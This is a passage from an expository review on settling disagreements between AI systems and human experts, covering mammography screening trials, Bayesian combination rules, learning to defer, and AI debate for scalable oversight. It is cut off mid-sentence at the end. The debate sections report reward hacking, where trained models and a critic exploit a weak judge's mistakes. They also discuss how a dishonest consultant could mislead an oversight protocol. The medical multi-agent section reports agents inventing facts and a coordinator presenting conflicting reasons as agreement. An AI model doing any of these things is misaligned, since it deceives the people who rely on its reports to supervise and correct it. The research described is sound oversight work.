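If AI systems and radiologists missed recognisably different cancers, an arbiter could use the appearance of a disputed spot to decide which to believe. Van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers*, looked for such differences in 26 cancers, of which the AI had missed 15 and human readers 11. The cancers missed by the AI were smaller, with a median size of 9 mm, compared with 21 mm for those missed by human readers.

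Fourteen radiologists who reviewed the images often disagreed about what they saw, with agreement scores below 0.40. Their descriptions did not differ reliably between the two groups of cancers. The study counted a cancer as missed by people if even one reader called it normal, so double reading might have caught some of the 11. Size alone is a weak guide for an arbiter, who doesn't yet know whether the spot is a cancer.

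The reader's experience may be more useful. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, a study from Singapore, counted how often each was right when a radiologist and an AI system disagreed. The AI was right in 55% of its disagreements with consultants and 67% of those with junior residents. But about 70% of these disagreements concerned cancers. In ordinary screening, nearly all disagreements concern women without cancer, as did 93% of the cases arbitrated in the British study, so a rule based on the Singapore figures would accept the AI's flags far too often.

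### An alert before arbitration

The German PRAIM study, by Eisemann and colleagues, used AI earlier, while the radiologist was still deciding. It covered 461,818 women and 119 radiologists between July 2021 and February 2023.

In the group with AI support, the software rated 3,959 examinations, or 1.5%, as highly suspicious. Radiologists had called 2,233 of these normal, which triggered the alert described earlier, and they accepted almost half of the alerts. The alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses, 142 of them invasive, or about nine cancers per 100 alerts. The Swedish trial and the smaller German study found about one per 100 AI-only flags. This software's stricter threshold probably explains much of the difference, since the third-reader software flagged 8% of examinations.

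Eisemann and colleagues write that the 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed. The true number may be lower, because the other radiologist might have flagged some of the same women without an alert.

After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled women about equally often in both groups. More than half of the additional cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts, which may never become dangerous. The increase in invasive cancers was not statistically significant.

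Radiologists chose whether to use the AI viewer for each examination, so assignment to the two groups was not random. The "normal" tags in their worklist influenced the choice. Some read the tagged examinations in the AI viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the AI viewer at first could not enlarge all four images together. The AI group therefore received too many easy cases.

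Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this by giving the most weight to comparable examinations, based on which radiologists had read them and whether the software had tagged them as normal. The correction lowered the recall rate in the AI group from 44.5 to 37.4 per 1,000, while the rate in the other group barely changed, from 38.4 to 38.3. The finding that AI did not increase recalls therefore depends on the correction.

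The adjustment could not account for everything a radiologist might have noticed in an image before choosing her software. To check for remaining bias, the researchers analysed a sham intervention that should have had no effect on cancer detection. The estimated effect was 0.8%, but the interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so a moderate bias remains possible. The study also had no long-term follow-up of the women whose alerts radiologists rejected, so it cannot show how often those rejections were right.

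### What randomised trials have tested so far

The Swedish MASAI trial avoided the selection problem in PRAIM by randomly assigning women to standard double reading or to a system in which AI helped decide whether one or two radiologists read each examination and marked suspicious areas for them (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, 2026). HealthDay's *AI supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports that, among almost 106,000 women, there were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without it. The difference was not statistically significant, but it met the trial's standard for showing that AI was not worse. Ya Libnan's *AI helped doctors find 29% more breast cancers* (2026) reports that sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without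 it, and that specificity was the same.

This is the best evidence that screening with AI can find more cancers without more false alarms. It does not show how to arbitrate, because the trial both changed the number of readers and showed them the AI's marks. Not all AI arrangements bring the same benefit. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) combined 13 studies with 1.03 million screenings and found that, on average, arrangements with AI detected about as many cancers and recalled about as many women as double reading.

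A larger British trial has begun recruiting. NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* describes plans to include nearly 700,000 women at 30 sites and test whether AI would allow most examinations to be read by just one specialist. Testing whether arbiters should see the AI's marks would require a different comparison, with disputed cases randomly assigned to arbitration with or without the marks.

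## Using track records to combine or allocate judgements

In screening, an arbiter usually uses her own judgement to decide how much weight to give a radiologist's verdict and an AI system's mark. A clinic that has recorded how often the radiologist and the AI system were right can calculate those weights instead. It can also use the records to decide which cases an expert needs to see.

### Combining an AI's probability with an expert's verdict

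Suppose an AI system gives a woman a 0.70 probability of cancer, and an expert who has not seen that figure says she does not have it. The expert's record shows a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9. As in the Dawid-Skene model, her "no" multiplies the odds of cancer by (1 − 0.8) / 0.9, or 0.2 / 0.9. The AI's 0.70 corresponds to odds of 0.7 / 0.3, so Bayes' rule gives:

combined odds = (0.7 / 0.3) × (0.2 / 0.9) ≈ 0.52

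This is a probability of about 0.34. If the expert had said "cancer", the odds would have risen by a factor of 0.8 / 0.1, giving a probability of 0.95. A clinic that recalls women whose probability of cancer is above 5% should therefore recall this woman despite the expert's verdict.

*Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration* (Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers, 2021) applies the same rule to questions with many possible answers. For each answer, the method multiplies the AI's probability by how often the person gave their current response in past cases where that answer was correct. It then rescales the results to add up to 1.

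The AI's probabilities have to be calibrated first, because image classifiers are often overconfident. If only half of the women whom the AI scores at 0.70 have cancer, the expert's "no" lowers the probability to 0.18, not 0.34.

Kerrigan and colleagues tested the method on two sets of everyday photographs. On the first, the classifier was wrong 6.1% of the time, the person 4.6% and the combination 2.9%. On the second, which used distorted images, the figures were 11.1%, 10.0% and 6.6%. For one picture of a bear, the person said "dog" and the classifier gave "bear" a calibrated probability of 0.78. The combined prediction was still "bear", with a probability of 0.74.

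### When the errors are related

The calculation assumes that the expert's error rates are the same whatever score the AI gives. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) considers this plausible for easy cases, where people's mistakes are rare and haphazard. The assumption fails when the same kinds of patient or image flaws mislead both the expert and the AI.

Suppose some harmless shadows raise the AI's score and also look like cancer to the expert. Among healthy women whom the AI scores near 0.70, the expert might clear only 60% instead of 90%. Her "no" then lowers the probability of cancer to 0.44 instead of 0.34, and her "yes" raises it to 0.82 instead of 0.95.

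Related errors do not always make her "no" weaker evidence. If the cancers that the AI scores near 0.70 are also easy for her to see, her sensitivity for them might be 0.9. If her specificity is still 0.6, her "no" lowers the probability to 0.28. The clinic therefore needs her error rates for cases with similar AI scores, because a single correlation figure does not show which way to adjust the result.

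Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, proved that as the AI approaches the best possible predictor, the independence assumption fails and the combined probabilities become less well calibrated. One way to handle this is to estimate the relationship between human and AI judgements from past cases. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, developed a framework that accounts for how people and algorithms express confidence. The model in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* similarly uses the person's confidence ratings and estimates the correlation between their judgements and the machine's.

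People who combine evidence in their heads can make the same mistake as the simple formula, counting a test twice when their own judgement and the AI's advice both rest on it. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) modelled a person who always ignores such overlap. AI advice helps her when the overlap is small, but when it is moderate, advice from a weak AI makes her decisions worse than they would be with no advice. When the overlap is large, either she or the AI would do better alone than she does with advice. They also conclude that the AI should eventually decide alone once it improves enough, but this conclusion assumes that people never learn to allow for the overlap.

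### Learning to defer

Combining two answers requires an expert to look at every case. Learning to defer instead trains a system to decide whether to answer a case itself or pass it to an expert. The training objective is to minimise an average loss:

loss = share of cases the AI keeps and gets wrong + share the expert receives and gets wrong + *c* × share deferred

The best rule is to defer to the expert when their chance of being right on a case exceeds the AI's by more than the penalty for consulting them, measured in errors. In an experiment in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026), each consultation counted as 0.05 of an error. At that penalty, if there is none for using the AI, the expert has to be more than five percentage points more likely to be right.

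In the cancer example, the AI's best answer is "cancer", which has a 0.70 chance of being right. If the errors are independent, the expert's chance of being right is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.83, so the system should defer to the expert unless *c* is above 0.13. If the AI had instead given cancer a probability of 0.95, the expert's chance would be about 0.81, and the system should keep the case.

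This loss counts a missed cancer and a false alarm equally. The system would defer the first case to the expert, who would say "no cancer", and the clinic would not recall a woman whose combined probability of cancer is 0.34. A clinic that considers missed cancers worse has to give them more weight during training.

In 1957, Chow studied classifiers that could decline to answer. In 2018, Madras and colleagues added a model of what happens after the classifier declines, so that the system could consider the strengths and biases of the expert who takes over. Such systems are hard to train by counting errors, because a small change to a classifier usually leaves the count unchanged and so gives the training program little guidance. Mozannar and Sontag solved this problem in 2020.

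*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) describes a classifier with an extra output, "defer", alongside its possible answers. Training raises the score of the correct answer on every case, and also raises the score of "defer" on cases the expert got right. In use, the system defers whenever "defer" scores at least as high as every answer. Mozannar and Sontag proved that minimising this substitute loss also minimises the loss it replaces, which is the combined error rate of the classifier and the expert.

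The system can estimate how likely the expert is to be right only from information it can observe. A doctor may see that one of two patients with identical records is much sicker, which makes her more accurate than the records suggest. Nalisnick and colleagues showed that when an expert uses information the system lacks, a deferral rule will usually make some mistakes that no amount of training can remove.

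### When experts differ or change

A clinic with several experts needs to choose between the AI and an expert, and also which expert to use. In the online experiment, each of three simulated experts knew about four of ten kinds of image. The deferral system learned to send images to the more suitable experts, while a simpler system picked an expert at random whenever the AI's confidence was below 50%.

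Training a system to defer to experts usually requires the experts' answers on many cases whose correct answers are known. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) describes attempts to reduce the number of answers needed by asking only some of the experts about each case. Other researchers have developed systems that can defer to experts who took no part in the training.

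An expert's accuracy can also change during the day. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists in which specificity fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. They trained deferral systems that account for the time and, in one version, whether the expert's recent answers were right.

Mou and colleagues simulated experts whose accuracy was modelled on that of three people who had labelled photographs. Using the time and recent answers to decide when to defer raised overall accuracy by 3.3, 2.2 and 0.9 percentage points compared with ordinary deferral. With the people's actual answers, the gains were 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, although the last was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

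Removing the information about recent answers reduced accuracy by at most 0.36 points. Most of the gain therefore came from knowing when in a session each person's accuracy usually dropped. Recent answers mattered more when an expert departed from their usual pattern. The chest X-ray results are weaker evidence about doctors, because Mou and colleagues simulated the radiologist and exaggerated the decline in accuracy to make the methods easier to compare.

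Deferral can change how well an expert performs. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) trained three deferral systems on chest X-rays in which the rarer class made up 3.2% of the training images. When the systems deferred about 10% of all cases, they deferred 38–48% of those in the rarer class. This may be desirable if the rarer class is a dangerous disease, but it gives the expert an unusual mix of cases.

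To test the effect on people, Pesenti and colleagues asked 226 participants to classify 150 images of galaxies as smooth or not smooth. When half the images were smooth, participants correctly classified 72% of the smooth ones. When 90% were smooth, that fell to 62%. After a long run of identical answers, participants in the unbalanced groups were more likely to switch to a wrong answer, perhaps because they expected a more even mix.

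The participants were not professional astronomers and received no feedback, so experts may react differently. Still, a doctor's error rate on ordinary cases may not apply to the cases that an AI system defers to her. Her clinic should measure her accuracy on those cases and tell her that their mix is unusual.

### Choosing which question to ask

An expert may need to judge only part of a case. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, call the choice of parts "dispatching" human effort. An AI system first scores every part, and a rule then selects those worth an expert's attention. The simplest version of the rule, which assumes linear relationships, is:

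value of asking = (effect on the outcome)² × (variance in the expert's judgement that the AI's scores do not predict)

The effect is how much the predicted outcome changes for each point of the expert's judgement that the AI's scores did not predict. Here is an invented example for a research paper:

| Part | AI's and expert's scores | Average gap | Unpredicted variance | Effect per point | Value of asking |
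|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originality | AI always gives 5; expert gives 4 or 6 equally often | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Evidence | AI is always exactly 2 points too high | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Formatting | AI always gives 5; expert gives 2 or 8 equally often | 3 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

The AI and the expert disagree least about originality, but it is the only part worth asking the expert about. The expert's score for evidence can be predicted by subtracting 2 from the AI's. Their formatting scores differ most, but neither score helps predict the outcome.

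Tan and colleagues tested the rule on 3,408 papers submitted to the AI conference ICLR in 2019 and 2021. They divided each review into ten aspects, such as originality, clarity and the quality of the evidence. The outcome was each paper's average reviewer score, on a scale of 1 to 10. Three inexpensive language models scored the aspects, and a language model extracted the human judgements from the existing reviews.

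The average prediction error was about 0.70 points with GPT-5-mini's aspect scores alone. Adding the human judgements on three selected aspects reduced it to 0.475, slightly below the 0.481 for all ten human judgements without the AI's scores. In every test with all three models, the rule chose the same three aspects: evidence, originality and significance.

Choosing the two aspects with the largest predicted disagreement gave an error 0.08–0.14 points higher than the rule did, and choosing aspects at random raised the error by a similar amount. Choosing aspects only by their effect on the outcome also did poorly, and was significantly worse than random choice in 11 of 18 comparisons. But a fixed list of the three most useful aspects did as well as the rule, so this conference would not need to select aspects separately for each paper.

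The human judgements came from the same reviews as the scores they predicted, which makes the results look better. When Tan and colleagues used one reviewer's judgements to predict the other reviewers' average score, two selected aspects still gave 86–94% of the improvement from using all ten. These results show how well the method reproduces reviewers' opinions. They don't show whether it helps a conference choose better papers, or how much time it would save reviewers, who would still need to read the paper.

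The rule can miss rare but serious problems. Only 1.6–3.8% of the reviews discussed ethics, so ethical judgements varied little and the rule never selected them. Tan and colleagues recommend always having a person check such aspects, regardless of the rule. This added one question per paper and barely changed the prediction error.

### Adding to and removing from an expert's list

When the correct answer is uncertain, an expert can list several possible answers. In *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025), an algorithm then turns her list into a collaborative prediction set, using one probability threshold to decide which of her answers to keep and another to decide which new ones to add.

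Suppose the algorithm keeps a doctor's diagnosis if the AI gives it a probability of at least 2%, and adds one the doctor omitted if the AI gives it at least 40%. She lists pneumonia and bronchitis. The AI gives pneumonia 45%, bronchitis 1% and a blood clot in the lung 50%. The final list is pneumonia and a blood clot.

The algorithm sets the thresholds from past cases with known answers. To keep at least 95% of the correct answers that the doctor lists, it chooses a threshold that the AI's probability met or exceeded for at least 95% of such answers in those cases. It chooses a second threshold in the same way to recover 70% of the correct answers that she omits. It adjusts both thresholds slightly to allow for the limited number of past cases.

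These two rates hold on average if the past and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The guarantee holds even if the AI's probabilities are inaccurate, although poor probabilities produce longer lists. The rates may still differ between types of patient.

Exchangeability can fail if doctors change how they write their lists, for example by listing fewer diagnoses because they expect the algorithm to add the missing ones. Noorani and colleagues therefore developed a second version that adjusts the thresholds after each case. It makes no assumption about how cases or people change, but it needs the correct answer after every case, and its guarantee covers only the long-run average.

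The guarantees are also looser when there are fewer cases. Suppose an expert's lists contain the correct answer in 1,000 of 1,250 cases, and the algorithm adjusts its thresholds with a step size of 0.05. The formula guarantees that the share of correct answers lost from her lists is within 2.1 percentage points of the 5% target. For the 250 cases where she omitted the correct answer, it guarantees only that the recovery rate is within 8.3 points of 70%.

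In a test with heavily distorted photographs, lists of the two labels that people chose most often contained the correct answer 80% of the time. The edited lists contained it 90% of the time and had an average of 1.49 labels. The AI alone needed 1.65 labels to do about as well. (The paper's table labels 0.70 as the permitted failure rate for recovering omitted answers, but the results match a recovery rate of 0.70.)

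Noorani and colleagues also tested GPT-5 on invented patient records. Lists of up to two diagnoses improved from 87% to 93% correct, and their average length fell from 1.95 to 1.65. Those lists came from a rule-based diagnostic program, so the test does not show how doctors would behave. Someone would still have to choose a treatment when the final list contains more than one diagnosis.

### When a combination can beat both members

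A combination outperforms both the person and the AI only if it settles disputes well in both directions. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, express this as two conditions for yes-or-no questions. They apply when the final decision always follows an answer that the person and the AI share:

- When the decision follows the person against the AI, the person is right more than half the time.
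- When it follows the AI against the person, the AI is right more than half the time.

The final decision beats the AI if and only if the first condition holds, and beats the person if and only if the second does. The first condition is the same test applied to overrides earlier. If the final decision sometimes rejects an answer the AI and the person agree on, its net gain from settling their disagreements must also exceed any net loss from those rejections.

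Campagner and colleagues checked the conditions in seven sets of medical decisions. Doctors answered first, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision. The last column comes from the published counts.

| Task | Doctors alone | AI alone | Final decision | Doctors right when they kept their answer against the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 46% |
| Heart tracings | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% |
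| Risk of bleeding in the gut | 73% | 83% | 78% | 39% |
| Inflammation of the small bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% | 49% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 83% |
| Severity of ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 59% |
| Growths in the bowel | 77% | 73% | 80% | 79% |

In the last three rows, the final decisions were more accurate than either the doctors or the AI alone. In the first four, the AI was more accurate than the doctors, and their final decisions were less accurate than the AI's. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting its errors.

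The counts suggest instead that doctors overrode the AI too often when it was right. In those four sets, they kept their own answers in 68–87% of disputes with it. But the AI was simulated in all four, so the sets are a poor test of how doctors respond to a strong system over months of use.

Knowing each member's overall accuracy is not enough to avoid this. Nalisnick and colleagues describe a proof by Peng and colleagues about fixed rules that use only calibrated probabilities from two or more judges. Apart from trivial rules, such as always following the same judge, none can guarantee that it will never do worse than the worst judge, because the probabilities do not show how the judges' errors overlap. A clinic therefore needs to record who was right in past disputes, ideally by type of case.

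### What the records leave out

Such records take longer to collect when the disease is rare. If six in 1,000 women have cancer, a clinic has to screen about 3,300 women to find 20 cases. An expert who flagged 16 of those 20 has an estimated sensitivity of 0.8, with a 95% interval of about 0.58 to 0.92. In the opening example, that uncertainty alone means the combined probability could be anywhere from 0.17 to 0.52.

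Kerrigan and colleagues obtained good results from only ten labelled photographs by first assuming that the person was about as accurate as the classifier, then adjusting that assumption with the data. This works well for recognising animals and vehicles, which most people do accurately. But ten screening examinations would probably include no cancers, so the result would depend almost entirely on the starting assumption. They also have a version that needs no correct answers, but it extends the Dawid-Skene model and can fail in the same way when errors are correlated.

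A record from one population may also mislead in another. Suppose the AI's 0.70 was calibrated in a hospital where 20% of patients had cancer, and a second hospital, where only 5% do, starts using the AI. If cancers and healthy tissue look the same in both hospitals, the 0.70 should fall to 0.33. After the expert's "no", the combined probability is about 0.10 instead of 0.34. If the second hospital also sees different kinds of tumour, the error rates of both the AI and the expert need to be measured again there.

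Gaps in a track record are hardest to notice when the decision determines whether anyone learns the outcome. Suppose 100 women have cancer, an expert flags 80 of them, and the clinic tests only the women she flags. Its records then contain 80 cancers, all of which she found, so her sensitivity appears to be 100% instead of 80%. With that figure, the formula would give a zero probability of cancer whenever she says "no", whatever the AI's score. Lenders have a similar problem because they don't learn whether the applicants they rejected would have repaid.

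A system that defers cases to an expert gets data on her accuracy only from the cases it sends her, so if it stops sending cases when she is tired, it cannot detect when she has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest occasionally deferring cases to find out. Tan and colleagues similarly recommend full human reviews of a random sample.

To do this, the clinic would offer further tests to a random sample of the women whom the expert cleared. If it tested 10% of them, it would expect to find two of the 20 missed cancers. Counting each of those two as ten restores the estimated sensitivity to 80 / (80 + 20), or 80%. But the estimate would be 89% if the clinic found one cancer and 67% if it found four, so it would need several years of such tests before it could rely on the figure.

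## Having the parties argue out their disagreement

A track record helps little when a question is unlike earlier ones, or when the person choosing between two AI systems knows less about the subject than either system does. That person can instead have the two systems argue, then judge the arguments.

In AI debate, two systems defend opposing answers before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors. They hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than telling one convincingly, so that a judge who could not have worked out the answer alone might still notice when one side's case had been refuted. But they left open whether people could follow such debates.

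### Tests of AI debate

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, published in October 2026, reports an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about little-known developments in science and technology, such as American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s. Each side had three turns of up to 100 words. Before reading a debate, 41.3% of the human judges chose the right answer, and afterwards 57.6% did. Other judges questioned a single AI consultant that argued for an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

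The improvement after debate was statistically significant, but the evidence that debate works better than a single consultant is weaker. The two groups started ten percentage points apart and finished nine points apart. Judging from the percentages, one group had about 90 people and the other about 80, so a final gap of that size could be due to chance.

Letting judges discuss the question after the debate did not significantly improve their accuracy, whether they talked to other people or to two AI models that each took one side. Judges who were at least 75% confident after a debate were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges. Results were less consistent when AI models were the judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that drop was not statistically significant.

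In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve mathematics problems, using a weaker model to reward the solutions it judged correct. Models trained this way often learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, which is called reward hacking. In the debate version of this training, Gemini also played a critic who argued that each solution was wrong.

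Without the critic, accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined as training continued. With the critic, it peaked at 74.7% and held up for much longer. Training on the true answers, which are unavailable for many real tasks, reached 77.3%. The critic could also exploit the judge. In early runs it won almost every debate by writing at length, so the researchers had to limit it to 150 words or fewer.

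A critic is useful only if it knows something the judge doesn't. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems, with a critic that was free to agree with the proposed solution. In three pairs, the critic improved the judge's ability to tell right solutions from wrong ones by 7 to 16 points on a 100-point scale. A single critique gave most of the benefit. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked fewer claims when a critic took part. Five pairs are too few to establish that the critic's advantage over the judge explains the different results, but an organisation can check in advance whether its critic outperforms its judge.

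Hidden information explains some of debate's earlier successes. Elasky and colleagues recount that debate worked well in 2023 and 2024 when debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see. The advantage shrank when the judge could read the text too. A doctor and an AI system looking at the same scan are closer to the second situation.

### The Disagreement Resolution protocol

A debater has to keep defending its answer even if its opponent has shown that the answer is wrong. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, propose a procedure in which the two systems, called consultants, share the goal of finding the right answer and may change their minds:

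1. The consultants answer the question separately and give their reasons. The procedure continues only if their answers differ.
2. Each consultant reads the other's reasoning and looks for the crux. In practice, the instructions ask for a list of every conflict, such as a different number or an unstated assumption, and a verdict on who has the stronger argument about each.
3. Each consultant updates its confidence, keeps its answer or adopts the other's, and writes out its reasoning again.
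4. The exchange stops when the answers match, or after five turns.
5. A weaker model acts as judge. It reads the record and either accepts the agreed answer, chooses between the two remaining answers, or rejects both.

In one question, the task was to find a step in making 24 from 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each exactly once. Claude Sonnet 4 chose 3/7, because (3 + 3/7) × 7 = 24. GPT-4o chose 6, from 3 + 3. The answer depends on whether any calculation that starts with 3 + 3 can reach 24, which a judge can check without being good at puzzles. In the debate version, GPT-4o defended 6 for five rounds without giving such a calculation. The judge got this question right under both procedures.

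The exchange can end in agreement on the truth, agreement on an error, or a continued split. Jiang and colleagues express the judge's accuracy as follows, in slightly simplified notation:

accuracy ≈ (1 − *ε*₁) × *P*(agreement on the truth) + (1 − *ε*₂) × *P*(continued split) × *q*

Here *ε*₁ is the chance that the judge rejects an agreed answer, *ε*₂ is the chance that it rejects both answers in a split, and *q* is the chance that it picks the right one if it chooses between them. Agreement on an error has no term because it contributes almost nothing to accuracy. Suppose the consultants agree on the truth in 60 of 100 disputes, agree on an error in 36 and split in 4. A judge that accepts every agreement and guesses in the splits is right 62% of the time. Settling every split correctly would raise its accuracy only to 64%, so the result depends almost entirely on the consultants.

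### How the protocol compared with debate

Jiang and colleagues tested the protocol on 620 multiple-choice questions from three difficult benchmarks, GPQA, SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. They used two pairs of consultants and two weak judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. Disagreement Resolution did better than debate in ten of the 12 combinations of benchmark, consultant pair and judge. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

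| Procedure | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
| Debate | 52.2 | 46.3 | 49.2 |
| Judge reads both consultants' separate arguments | 59.3 | 54.6 | 57.0 |
| Disagreement Resolution | 56.5 | 67.6 | 62.1 |
| Stronger consultant alone | 64.4 | 64.9 | 64.6 |

The protocol's lead over debate, 62.1% to 49.2%, is due in large part to how badly debate did. Exactly one consultant was right at the start of every dispute, so choosing between their answers at random would have scored 50%. The protocol beat a judge who read the consultants' separate arguments by about five points overall, but did worse than that judge with the first pair.

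Always following the stronger consultant would have been slightly better. The same member of each pair was stronger on all three benchmarks, so a modest record of their past answers would have been enough to identify it. The protocol is more useful when neither side has a better record. Jiang and colleagues tested this by removing questions until each consultant was right about half the time. Across the 12 combinations, Disagreement Resolution averaged about 59% accuracy and debate about 42%. Discussion therefore usually moved the consultants towards the truth. But on Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 led the judges to the right answer only about 35% of the time.

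Disagreement Resolution's advantage over debate also depended on having a weak judge. With the first pair of consultants, the weakest judge on each benchmark did an average of 6.3 points better with Disagreement Resolution than with debate, but the two stronger judges did about three points better with debate.

### When the consultants are dishonest or both wrong

The judge is supposed to verify the answers the consultants agree on, but in the experiments it did little checking. GPT-4o-mini, as the judge, accepted 605 of 607 agreed answers, although its published accuracy implies that more than a third of them were wrong.

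The consultants' stated confidence would not have helped it much, because they were often as confident when wrong as when right. Jiang and colleagues measured calibration by the squared gap between confidence, with "high" counted as 0.75, and the result, counted as 1 for right and 0 for wrong. A model that always reported high confidence would score 0.06 when right and 0.56 when wrong, and the four consultants scored 0.07–0.14 when right and 0.41–0.55 when wrong. This poor calibration also weakens a proof in the paper that the protocol beats debate when the judge is weak enough. The proof guarantees agreement on the truth in at least 1 − 8*β* of disputes, where *β* is the squared gap. The consultants' squared gap averaged about 0.25 over all turns, which puts the guaranteed share below zero.

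Jiang and colleagues assume that the consultants generally follow instructions and reason reliably, and they write that a dishonest model would threaten both procedures similarly. They did not test that claim, and there is reason to doubt it. The honest side in a debate keeps objecting until the end, but under Disagreement Resolution, a dishonest consultant that persuades the honest one leaves nobody to point out the answer's flaws to the judge. Telling one consultant to flatter the other changed the result by at most one question in 126, but that prompt did not tell it to defend an answer it believed to be false.

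The experiment also excluded disputes in which both consultants started with wrong answers. Outside an experiment, nobody can remove those cases in advance. If both consultants are wrong in 30 of 100 disputes, and the protocol settles 62.1% of the other 70 correctly, overall accuracy is about 43%, unless the consultants sometimes find a third answer that is correct.

### False consensus among medical AI agents

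Some medical AI systems simulate a hospital team. Copies of a language model play specialists, comment on each other's opinions and pass them to a coordinating agent, which writes the conclusion. In *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025) examined six such systems on 14,400 test cases. The teams were sometimes more accurate than a single model, but often less accurate where the single model was already strong.

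In one case, three agents were asked which group of lymph nodes counts as distant rather than regional in oesophageal cancer. All three chose E, but the correct answer was G, and their reasons were incompatible. The internal medicine agent wrote that groups 1 to 20 are regional, but treated group 1 as an exception under some staging systems. The radiology agent placed group 1 outside the main regional groups, and the surgery agent added that group 20 was not regional either. The coordinating agent reported that all three agreed and described the conflict as a difference in terminology.

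Zhu and colleagues used an AI auditor to look for ten kinds of failure:

| Failure | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Agents repeat their first views without re-examining the evidence | 98.4% |
| An agent shows no specialist reasoning | 42.7% |
| The conclusion relies on an agent's role instead of the evidence | 28.8% |
| The chosen specialists do not suit the question | 22.7% |
| The coordinating agent contradicts its earlier conclusion without new evidence | 18.5% |
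| An agent invents or misreads a fact | 16.6% |
| A conflict stays unresolved during discussion | 9.3% |
| The conclusion ignores incompatible reasons | 5.5% |
| A wrong majority suppresses a correct minority | 5.1% |
| An agent does not use the required image or text | 4.6% |

The figure for unsuitable specialists covers only systems that choose their own specialists, and the figure for self-contradiction covers only cases with more than one round. Some failures are also more serious than others. An agent that repeats a correct opinion, for example, does no direct harm but doesn't provide a second check.

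The rates are approximate. Medical experts reviewed 200 failures the auditor had flagged and 200 instances it had cleared. They rejected 48 of the flags and found six failures among the cleared instances. The rates for common failures are therefore probably too high, while those for rare failures could be too high or too low.

The auditor flagged incompatible reasons in 3.4% of first-round summaries and 69.8% of third-round summaries. Cases that reach a third round are probably harder, which may explain part of the increase. But when discussion continues until the answers match, the remaining conflict is likely to be in the reasons.

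The agents also settled open disagreements poorly. On one brain scan, the radiology agent correctly saw enlarged ventricles (the fluid-filled spaces in the brain), but the coordinating agent sided with the two agents that called them normal, because they were the majority. On a pelvic scan, it adopted the radiology agent's answer because of that agent's role, although two other specialists disagreed. When agents disagree about a scan, the image should be examined again, whatever the majority view or the agents' roles.

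Using different models on a panel may help a correct minority keep its answer. The October 2026 debate study also formed panels of seven AI judges, some of them instructed to hold a false belief. In panels built from one model, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. The mixed panels were also more accurate to begin with, so the variety of models may not be the only reason for the difference.

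A doctor who receives a unanimous recommendation from such a system should see each agent's reasons, original vote and any change of answer, because three agents that cite three different staging rules have not confirmed each other's work, even when they agree.

### A person deliberating with an AI system

Experts on a panel can conform to one another's views, and adding an AI system to the discussion could reduce this problem or make it worse. *Towards Human-AI Deliberation* tested the simplest arrangement, a discussion between one person and one AI system.

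In *Towards Human-AI Deliberation* (2024), 153 people predicted whether applicants would get into an American graduate school. One group worked alone. A second group made their own predictions, then saw the AI's prediction with an explanation. A third group recorded how much each part of the application, such as grades, should raise or lower the chance of admission. They then saw the AI's view of each part and discussed with the AI where they disagreed.

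The AI could also change its view, using a weighted average:

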